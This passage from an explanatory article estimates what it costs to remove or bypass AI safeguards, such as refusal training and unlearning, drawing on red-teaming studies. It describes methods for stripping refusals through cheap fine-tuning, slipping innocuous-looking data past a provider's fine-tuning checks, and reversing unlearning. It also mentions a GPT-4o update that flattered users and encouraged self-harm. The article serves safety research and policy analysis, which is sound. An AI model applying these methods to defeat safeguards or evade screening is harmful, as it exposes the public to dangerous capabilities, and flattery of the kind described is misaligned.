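# How hard AI safeguards are to remove once they are in place

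## What removing a safeguard means and how its cost is measured

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm or helping someone else cause it. Some safeguards are built into the system, as when a developer trains a chatbot to decline requests for help with a weapon or keeps texts on the subject out of its training data. Others surround the system, such as filters on what users type, limits on who may use it, controls in computer chips, licences and laws. All of them take money or effort to put in place, and someone can undo nearly all of them. The money or effort needed to undo a safeguard varies enormously with the kind of safeguard and who is trying.

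### How a language model is made

Most of the measurements concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, software feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, which is the size of the error. Each adjustment is computed from a batch of examples and is called a step, or update.

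Developers train a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text and gives the model most of its knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The second stage, post-training, is far smaller. The developer trains the model on worked examples and rewards the answers that people prefer, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant and teaches it to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can continue this training on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports, while someone else might fine-tune it on answers to the requests it learned to refuse.

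Whether outsiders can do this depends on where the weights are. A closed model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (an API). Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, still on the provider's machines. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that after releasing a closed model, the provider can still update the filters, withdraw access, watch for misuse or shut the model down. The provider can do none of this to a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers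 found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI has no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

### Four quantities

*Installation cost* is what it takes to put a safeguard in place, including any usefulness the system loses. *Removal cost* is the computing, data, skill and money needed to undo it by the least demanding known method. The *asymmetry ratio* is removal cost divided by installation cost, so a ratio above 1 means the safeguard is harder to remove than to install. *Bypass cost* is what it takes to get the capability that removal would give without touching the safeguard.

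A user can bypass a safeguard by finding a wording that gets past a refusal (a jailbreak) or by choosing a different model that never had the safeguard. Another bypass is to supply the missing information. Casper and colleagues describe a model kept from learning about biological threats that still answered questions about them well when given a relevant textbook passage or paper. The most expensive bypass is to train an equivalent model from scratch. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, point out that because an attacker with enough computing power can always do this, there is a limit to how much protection any change to the weights can provide. That limit is high for a leading model and much lower for a small one.

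An attacker who wants the capability will either remove the safeguard or bypass it, whichever costs less, so the effective barrier is the lower of the two costs. The numbers below are invented.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Installation cost | $1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Removal cost | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Bypass cost | $300 | $900,000 |
| Asymmetry ratio | 50 | 0.2 |
| Effective barrier | $300 | $400,000 |

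The ratio compares the effort a developer puts into a safeguard with the effort it forces on an attacker, but it does not measure safety. Safeguard A has an excellent ratio, yet anyone with $300 can remove it. Safeguard B costs five times as much to install as to remove, but it keeps out everyone with less than $400,000 to spend.

How hard a safeguard is to bypass can also change even if no one alters the safeguard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag of advanced open-weight models behind the best closed ones at only several months. If a closed model is the only one with some dangerous skill, its safeguards may provide a lot of protection at first but little within a year, because open-weight models may have caught up. Policy analysts similarly estimate a release's "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to what existing models and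 other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many releases, each with a small marginal risk, can add up to a large total risk.

The effort of removing a safeguard can also fall sharply, because only one person has to do it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Once such a model is on a public site, the next user needs only the time it takes to download it.

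### Planned from the start, or added later

How much a safeguard costs to install depends heavily on when the developer adds it. Filtering the training data is the clearest example. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power later used to train the model. That is cheap for a developer who plans it before pretraining, although 1% of a very large training bill is still a lot of money. A developer who discovers the need afterwards, or who finds at the end of a long run that the filter let too much through, may have to pay for a second pretraining run.

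Adding a safeguard to a finished model usually takes little computing. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that takes under 15 seconds to apply to a model with 20 billion weights. When a safeguard is that quick to apply, the ratio of removal time to application time is high for almost any attack. A hypothetical one-hour attack would give a ratio of more than 240.

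More often, a safeguard added late makes the model less useful. Proud and Fram tried to delete one programming language, Perl, from a finished model with 8 billion weights without lowering the share of test problems it solved in Python or Bash by more than 10 percentage points. In one set of five runs that edited every layer of the network, three exceeded that limit for Bash before Perl performance had fallen to its target. There is no standard way to convert such a loss into dollars. Any asymmetry ratio that counts only computing therefore understates the burden of installing a safeguard late, probably by a lot.

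### Steps, tokens, exaFLOPs and dollars

Researchers report the effort needed to remove a safeguard in whatever unit suits their experiment. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites two early results on refusal training. One team undid the refusals of a 70-billion-weight model for under $200 of computing, and another did similar work with roughly one hundred examples. Both removals took little effort, but these figures don't show which took less.

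Steps are the most common unit and the hardest to compare across papers, because a step can contain any amount of data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a filtered language model for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which is about 30,500 tokens a step. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) worked with models that read protein sequences instead of text, and used steps of 262,144 tokens. At that size, 305 million tokens would fill only about 1,160 steps, so comparing the amount of data in the two papers by step count would be off by a factor of more than eight.

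Counting tokens fixes this but doesn't account for model size, and a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is about 6 × *N* × *D* operations for *N* weights and *D* tokens. For a model of 6.9 billion weights, the size that O'Brien and colleagues used, 305 million tokens come to about 12.6 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is 10^18 operations. Maiwald and colleagues convert exaFLOPs to money by assuming that an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, runs at 34% of its top speed and rents for $4 an hour. On those assumptions, one exaFLOP takes about 50 minutes and costs about $3.30, and restoring even their largest filtered model costs under $80. Dollar figures are easy to understand, but they go out of date whenever rental prices change.

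Some papers report the effort needed to remove a safeguard in relative terms. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a model trained with its method needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected by filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports the compute used in the attack as a share of pretraining compute, and finds that this share is smaller for larger models. The absolute compute needed may still rise with model size, because pretraining compute rises too. Multiples also leave out the absolute amount, so an attack that needs 20 times as many tokens may still need very few.

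All these figures omit some of the attacker's work, mostly the same parts. Maiwald and colleagues exclude finding and preparing the data, which they think is reasonable for proteins, where most sequences are public, but less so elsewhere. They also note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. The figures rarely include failed attempts either. Rathi and Radford chose, for each model, the setting that restored performance in the fewest steps. That is the right choice for a worst case, but an attacker would first have to find that setting. These omissions make the published numbers too low for a beginner. It is much less clear whether they matter to a competent attacker. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether getting the data is a real obstacle.

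It is also common to overstate how much fine-tuning an attack needs. When O'Brien and colleagues compiled earlier attacks for comparison, they listed the full length of each fine-tuning run rather than the point at which the attack succeeded, so an attack listed at 10,000 steps may have succeeded within the first 200.

### Recovery time

A more exact definition starts from the loss. Take the data that represent the forbidden skill and choose a threshold, ε. For a given attack *A*, the recovery time is the number of updates until the model's loss on those data falls to the threshold:

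τ(*A*) = the smallest *t* for which *L*(θ_t) ≤ ε

Here θ_t stands for the weights after *t* updates and *L* for the loss, averaged over any randomness in the attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery time this way and then takes the minimum over all the attacks under consideration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three attacks need 5,000, 800 and 40 updates. The safeguard's recovery time is 40 updates rather than the average of about 1,950, because an attacker can choose the fastest attack.

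Attacks on the same safeguard can differ this much in practice. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested TAR, a safeguard built to withstand fine-tuning, using a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology. With one setting of the attack, 510 fine-tuning steps raised the model's score only from 29% to 31%, while about 66 steps with another setting raised it above 60%. The fastest attack may not involve fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried simpler methods that involve no further training against safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Harmful requests succeeded 16% to 97% of the time, compared with less than 10% without an attack.

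Every measured recovery time is therefore an upper limit on the true one. A new attack can lower the figure, and no number of failed attacks can prove that it won't fall. Only a mathematical argument covering all attacks of some class could do that. Counting updates also misses some of the effort. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues start counting after any preparation of the model, so the effort of preparing it needs to be recorded separately.

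The compute needed to remove a safeguard depends as much on the threshold for success as on the attack. Most studies of filtering count a model as recovered when it matches one that never had the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues checked for this only every few hundred steps, so they report ranges. Their largest model recovered after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs when tested on predicting hidden parts of viral proteins, and after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs when tested on predicting the effects of mutations. An attacker who needs only the second skill, or only part of it, would need less compute than the first range suggests.

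The comparison model also has to be chosen carefully, because a model that is worse at everything may relearn slowly for that reason alone. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore repeated their test against filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that these models had the same general knowledge as the ones trained with their method. Their method still did well in this comparison.

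### Who does the removing

Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These matter most for the largest group, users who have the weights. They can work in private and try as often as they like, and they mainly need skill and a rented chip. Some of them remove safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore treat accidental misuse and motivated attack as separate problems. A safeguard that a determined expert can remove in an afternoon may still work well against accidents.

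*A thief* must first obtain the weights of a closed model, which is likely to be the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends a framework first built for model weights to cover research secrets, and distinguishes five levels of attacker by operational capacity. A thief who succeeds is in the same position as any other user with the weights, but probably has a more capable model.

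*The developer* can withdraw a safeguard without an attack because it holds the weights, the training data and the servers. *A government* can repeal a law that requires a safeguard, pass one that forbids it, or pressure a developer to withdraw it.

How hard a safeguard is to remove depends on the safeguard and on who is trying to remove it. If a filter on a provider's servers blocks dangerous answers, a customer who reaches the model through an API cannot remove it and has to look for a bypass. A thief who takes only the weights leaves the filter behind, and the developer can switch it off by changing a configuration. Anyone with the weights can remove refusal training with little compute. Researchers have also removed it from a closed model through the provider's own fine-tuning service, where the provider can at least inspect the data and close the account. The order of difficulty reverses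 for a legal duty, which a user with a rented chip can violate but cannot repeal. Developers and legislatures are held back mostly by reputation, liability, contracts and votes. None of these can be converted into exaFLOPs, so the asymmetry ratio for these two removers is a matter of judgement.

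## Refusal training

Most commercial chatbots decline some requests because their developers trained them to, usually with human feedback. This refusal training may take a large developer months and a lot of paid human judgement, but someone who has the model's weights can undo it for a few dollars.

### From human comparisons to refusals

The standard method of refusal training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes it in detail for Llama 2-Chat, a family of open-weight chatbots with up to 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2023.

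Meta began with examples in which annotators wrote both a prompt and a good answer, sometimes a polite refusal. The company stopped at 27,540 examples after noticing that the model's own answers were often as good as the handwritten ones.

In the next stage, an annotator wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately because the two can conflict. Clear instructions for making a bomb, for example, are helpful but unsafe.

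People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so Meta trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It starts as a copy of the chat model but outputs a single score, *r*, instead of the next token. For a prompt *x* with a chosen answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r, training reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_c) − *r*(*x*, *y*_r))

Here σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score, 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The safety model gave the higher score to the answer annotators preferred in 64.5% of the comparisons held back for testing, and in 94.3% of those where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better.

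Finally, the chat model generates answers, the reward models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts *p* and generated answers *g*, is

*R*(*g* | *p*) = *R̃*(*g* | *p*) − β · D_KL(π(*g* | *p*) ‖ π₀(*g* | *p*))

The first term, *R̃*, is a rescaled reward. It comes from the safety model if the prompt is tagged as risky or the answer has a very low safety score, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. The second term is a penalty for drifting from the original model. π gives the probabilities of answers under the model in training, π₀ gives them under the original model, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two differ. The divergence is an average over answers, and an answer that has become ten times as likely adds the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, to that average. The constant β sets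 how strong the penalty is, and Meta used 0.005 for its largest model. The penalty keeps training stable and makes it harder for the model to find answers that score well with the reward model but that people don't like.

Meta trained five successive versions of the model this way, collecting new human comparisons every week. Each round needed new comparisons because a reward model becomes unreliable when the chat model starts producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

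### What the training leaves in place

This objective does not reward the model for losing knowledge. The reward depends only on the answer, so a model that knows how to build a weapon but refuses to explain it gets the same score as one that never knew and refuses in the same words. The drift penalty also favours small changes. Meta had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly because this let the model learn safe behaviour from fewer examples.

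Later experiments are consistent with this account. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining gives a model internal representations of harmful content, and that refusal training mainly connects these to a refusal at the output. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, of 7 and 8 billion weights, on 100 harmless examples, which weakened their refusals. In the one model they examined internally, the signal in favour of refusing still grew from layer to layer, but a signal in favour of complying now grew faster and outweighed it. Copying the final layer's internal state from the intact model into the weakened one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing.

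They also measured how sensitive the model's answers were to small changes in its weights. After the harmless fine-tuning, the sensitivity of refusals in part of the final layer had risen 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. This would help explain why models lose refusals before they lose knowledge. The models in these experiments had learned to refuse from worked examples and from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses human comparisons without a separate reward model. It is less certain that the same explanation holds for full RLHF or for much larger models. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists two earlier studies that are consistent with it, one which found that fine-tuning can act as a thin wrapper around existing abilities, and another in which DPO bypassed a pretrained ability without removing it.

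### The cost of Llama 2's refusals, and of removing them

Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, but these covered helpfulness as well as safety, so the total overstates what the refusals alone required. Computing was a smaller part of the work. For the largest model, the last stage of optimisation took 200 to 400 rounds of about 330 seconds each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours on Meta's cluster. Pretraining that model took 1.72 million chip-hours.

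In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed almost all refusals from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2-Chat, using one chip and less than $200, including the cost of producing the training data. The original model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, and the altered one refused 0.6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose from 62% to 63%.

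Meta did not publish what it paid for the comparisons. Even if only a tenth of them concerned safety and each cost 10 cents, the refusals would have cost about $14,000 in human judgements, and the asymmetry ratio would be under 0.015. The true cost was probably much higher, which would make the ratio much lower.

Removal soon became even cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safeguards from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the successor to Llama 2, in 45 minutes on one chip for under $2.50. It also reports that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. By comparison, repeating Llama 2's largest pretraining run would cost $1.7 million at an assumed $1 per chip-hour.

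### Losing refusals to a few examples, or by accident

An attacker doesn't always need a model's weights to remove its refusal training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade before and after fine-tuning.

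| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it comply with most harmful requests. The same attack on the Llama model took five weight updates. The researchers contrasted the ten examples with the thousands or millions used in safety training, and inferred that such training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model".

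OpenAI checked customers' fine-tuning data at the time, but its checks flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used. GPT-4 recognised all of them when they used it as a checker. They also built a set of ten examples with no openly harmful content, which none of the checkers they tried flagged, including GPT-4. Fine-tuning on this set raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0% to 87.3%. They told OpenAI about their results before publishing, so the service may have changed since.

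The last two rows show that people can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions, of the sort a company might use to adapt a chatbot, and both weakened refusals. In both models, requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning tended to get through more often than others, so a company that tested only a few kinds of request could easily miss the change.

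Guo and colleagues found larger effects in newer models. After extra refusal training, their version of Llama 3.1 complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test, but after fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca, it complied with 85.7%. They describe the loss of general ability as mild, which seems fair for their Qwen model, whose MMLU score fell from 74% to 71%, but generous for Llama, which fell from 66% to 52%. The fine-tuning method also matters a lot. When the standard Llama model was fine-tuned with a method that changes far fewer parameters, it complied with 2.4% of harmful requests after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

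Repairing this kind of accident takes little effort. Ten examples of refusals brought compliance back to 0% in the models fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did the same in those fine-tuned on 5,000. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single example restored refusals to their earlier level, even after fine-tuning on harmful data. In the earlier experiments by Qi and colleagues, mixing 1,000 safety examples into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. They added the examples during fine-tuning, whereas Guo and colleagues added theirs afterwards, which may explain part of the difference.

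If these repairs count as installation, the asymmetry ratio, measured in examples, can rise above 1, because putting refusals back into a model that once had them can take fewer examples than removing them did. This helps a company that checks its model after fine-tuning, but it doesn't protect against an attacker, who won't make the repair.

### TamperBench

Because results depend so much on the choice of attack, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Two were fine-tuning on harmless text, to represent accidents. Six were forms of fine-tuning on harmful material, and one altered the model's internal states while it ran. For each form of fine-tuning on each model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They did not search over settings for the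 attack on internal states, which took seven to eight times as much computing per run.

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model complies with harmful requests and gives specific, convincing answers. They counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search can select a model that agrees to everything but has lost most of its ability. When the researchers selected only for harmfulness, one model with 8 billion weights dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

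All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special hardening scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Some smaller models scored lower on average, mostly because their harmful answers were of lower quality. They refused about as rarely as the larger models.

The set included base models, which had not been through the usual post-training, as a baseline for fully undoing refusal training. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its base version both refused 10% of harmful requests after tampering, so refusal training no longer had a measurable effect on Llama's refusal rate. The rest of the post-training still had some effect, since the Instruct model's harmful answers were slightly more specific and convincing. The Qwen3 models kept a little more of their resistance. At 4 billion weights, the post-trained version still refused 15% of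 the time, compared with 9% for its base model.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack, using the methods ReFAT, RR, CRL, TAR and LAT. Hardening generally made little difference. CRL's worst-case score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model, although it held up somewhat better under harmless fine-tuning (an average of 0.26 instead of 0.35). TAR did best, with a worst case of about 0.76, and it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average after malicious tampering. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one. Part of this gap came from answers in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%, which is still a very large loss of capability from applying TAR.

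Hossain and colleagues also applied seven hardening methods themselves to three models, and none of the methods withstood the full set of attacks. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack. After the researchers tuned one method, Booster, against this weaker attack, it cut the score of an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength attack raised the score to at least 0.82.

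Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test with one or two attacks each. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86 and 0.88. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, and the 8-billion-weight version reached 0.83 under the same kind of attack.

The exact scores depend on the grader. For the main results, a general-purpose model graded answers using a scoring guide. A second grader, built for the task, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct an average of 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.85 from the first, and gave TAR 0.41. TAR's advantage may therefore be larger than it appears from the worst-case figures. Neither grader tested whether a harmful answer would work.

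*TamperBench* reports the outcomes of its attacks but not their cost. If each attempt cost what *Badllama 3* reports for a 70-billion-weight model, 40 attempts would cost less than $100. The attacks differ, so this is a rough estimate, but the search doesn't look like much of an obstacle.

### Where refusal training still works

Refusal training still stops casual or impulsive users. The unaltered Llama 2-Chat refused 95% of the harmful requests in the test by Lermen and colleagues, and most people who ask a chatbot for something harmful probably don't go on to fine-tune it. A downloaded model also keeps its refusals unless its user alters it, although anyone who wants a version without them can usually find one that someone else has already altered.

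Users who can't change a model's weights may still find its refusal training easy to bypass. With a simple jailbreak, the unaltered Llama 2-Chat models refused only 35% to 55% of harmful requests. But the provider of a closed model can respond to such attempts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for hacking and biological weapons and can shut down accounts.

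Keeping the weights secret is not enough alone to protect refusal training if the provider sells fine-tuning. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article on the GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 experiments, notes that removing refusal training took similar money and effort for the closed model and the open one. It concludes that a closed model with a fine-tuning service carries risks closer to those of an open model. However, the provider of such a service can inspect the data, test the fine-tuned model, and add its own refusal examples before the customer can use the model.

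## Unlearning after training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker who removes the refusals can access it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of one subject (the forget domain) while keeping everything else (the retain domain). If this worked perfectly, a model stripped of its refusals would comply with dangerous requests but lack the knowledge to answer them.

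Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, to make a model forget particular people's data without retraining it. Erasing a model's knowledge of a field such as bioweapons research is harder, because the developer can't list every document that contributed to that knowledge and much of the field overlaps with ordinary biology.

### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with a test of hazardous knowledge. The test, WMDP, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Its questions cover knowledge that is close to hazardous knowledge or a precursor to it, so that the test could be published without revealing anything dangerous.

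RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes a token. Its loss has two terms. The forget term is

*L*_forget = average over forget tokens *t* of ‖*M*_new(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

Here *M*_new(*t*) is the list of activations at one chosen layer for token *t* in the edited model. The vector *u* has length 1 and a random direction, which the researchers draw once and then keep, and *c* sets how far the target *c* · *u* lies from zero. This term falls as the activations for hazardous text approach the same large, meaningless vector, whatever the text is about. The retain term is

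*L*_retain = average over retain tokens *t* of ‖*M*_new(*t*) − *M*_old(*t*)‖²

where *M*_old is the original model. It penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text. Training minimises *L*_forget + α · *L*_retain, and the constant α sets the balance.

In an invented example, the layer has only two activations, *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a text about a pathogen has activations (1, −2), which gives a forget loss of 5² + 10² = 125. If the edit also moves an ordinary word's activations from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), the retain loss is 0.25. With α at 100, that shift adds 25 to the total loss, so the edit reduces the total only if it lowers the forget loss by more than 25. A larger α protects the retain domain better but makes the unlearning weaker.

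Li and colleagues changed weights in only three layers. They took the forget text from biology papers and from hacking-related passages on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They also collected harmless texts on biology and computer security for the retain term, but found that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, since training on text too close to the forget domain could restore the knowledge.

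The later layers can't use the scrambled activations. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* argues mathematically that RMU lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The table shows scores before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP.

| Model | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
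|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Unlearning lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score only slightly, but the loss was larger in subjects close to the forget domain. Zephyr kept its scores in college biology and college computer science, but its scores in virology and computer security fell sharply, even though those questions cover introductory material. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a single word from the forget domain can also make an unlearned model misbehave on a harmless question.

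RMU takes very little computing. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, and each run took 90 updates on fewer than two million tokens. At $3.30 per exaFLOP, a run costs about ten cents, though they also had to search for good settings and prepare the data.

### Hidden or erased?

RMU passed its first tests. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answers to WMDP questions from the edited models' activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also searched automatically for prompts that would extract two hazardous answers from Yi-34B. The search succeeded against the original model in under 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the edited one after 2,500. Even so, because they had edited only three layers, they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge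 more than unlearns it". They mainly had closed models in mind, where the provider can apply unlearning after a customer's fine-tuning and the customer can't change the weights afterwards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it after the unlearning.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that separates hiding from erasing. They began with a strict definition. Let *Y* be the correct answer to a question, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has erased the answer only if

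*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after perfect unlearning would look no different.

Nobody can compute how much unlearned knowledge remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger approximated it. They divided facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the dates of unrelated events, into five groups of 157. After applying unlearning to all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Since the model can't infer the fifth group from the other four, any knowledge of it that returns was probably still in the weights.

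The researchers tried RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, at strengths that lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5%. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models recovered to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. That ratio slightly overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract guessing. If the original scored 60% and the unlearned model 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 28 of the 35 points above the guessing level of 25%, or 80%, which is still most of the knowledge. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until retain accuracy fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the forgotten material.

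With the two methods other than RMU, unlearned facts were harder to recover if the model had learned them late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birthdays and then unlearned them. Recovery was below 35%, hardly better than the 31.2% that a model with no knowledge of the birthdays could reach. Many unlearning tests also start by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so they probably make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

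An informal research note from 2024, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, examined the internals of the edited Zephyr model. On hazardous prompts, the edited layers added a large, fixed disturbance to the activations that drowned out everything else. Cancelling this disturbance, with no retraining, recovered about 71% of the lost score in biosecurity and 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores in the table, that would bring Zephyr back to about 54% and 35%. The rest of the knowledge was not recovered, so RMU may also do some deeper damage. The note suggests that RMU repurposes neurons the model had used for the subject, but a preliminary check was inconclusive.

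Newer results mostly agree. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports one paper's conclusion that unlearning is about as easy to reverse as ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide what the model knows. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) modestly retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1. The RMU version's accuracy on the domain it was meant to forget rose by 27 percentage points. Some other versions regained little, but only because unlearning had already severely damaged their general behaviour.

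Hardening can delay relearning a little. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), a hardened version of the reasoning model QwQ gave deceptive answers about 4% of the time after an attack with ten examples, but about 84% after one with twenty-five. Hardening worked better on a second model, where it cut relearned deception by about half.

The best recent evidence that unlearning can last is *RepSelect* (2026), which edits the model only along directions in which its activations vary little. An 8-billion-weight Llama model unlearned more with this method than with competing ones, and it relearned less, even at its worst point in ten passes through the attacker's data. RMU barely changed the model's answers when held to the same limit on side effects. RepSelect's results are promising, but independent attackers have often broken methods that did well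 in their inventors' own tests.

### Reflection's tests on harmless subjects

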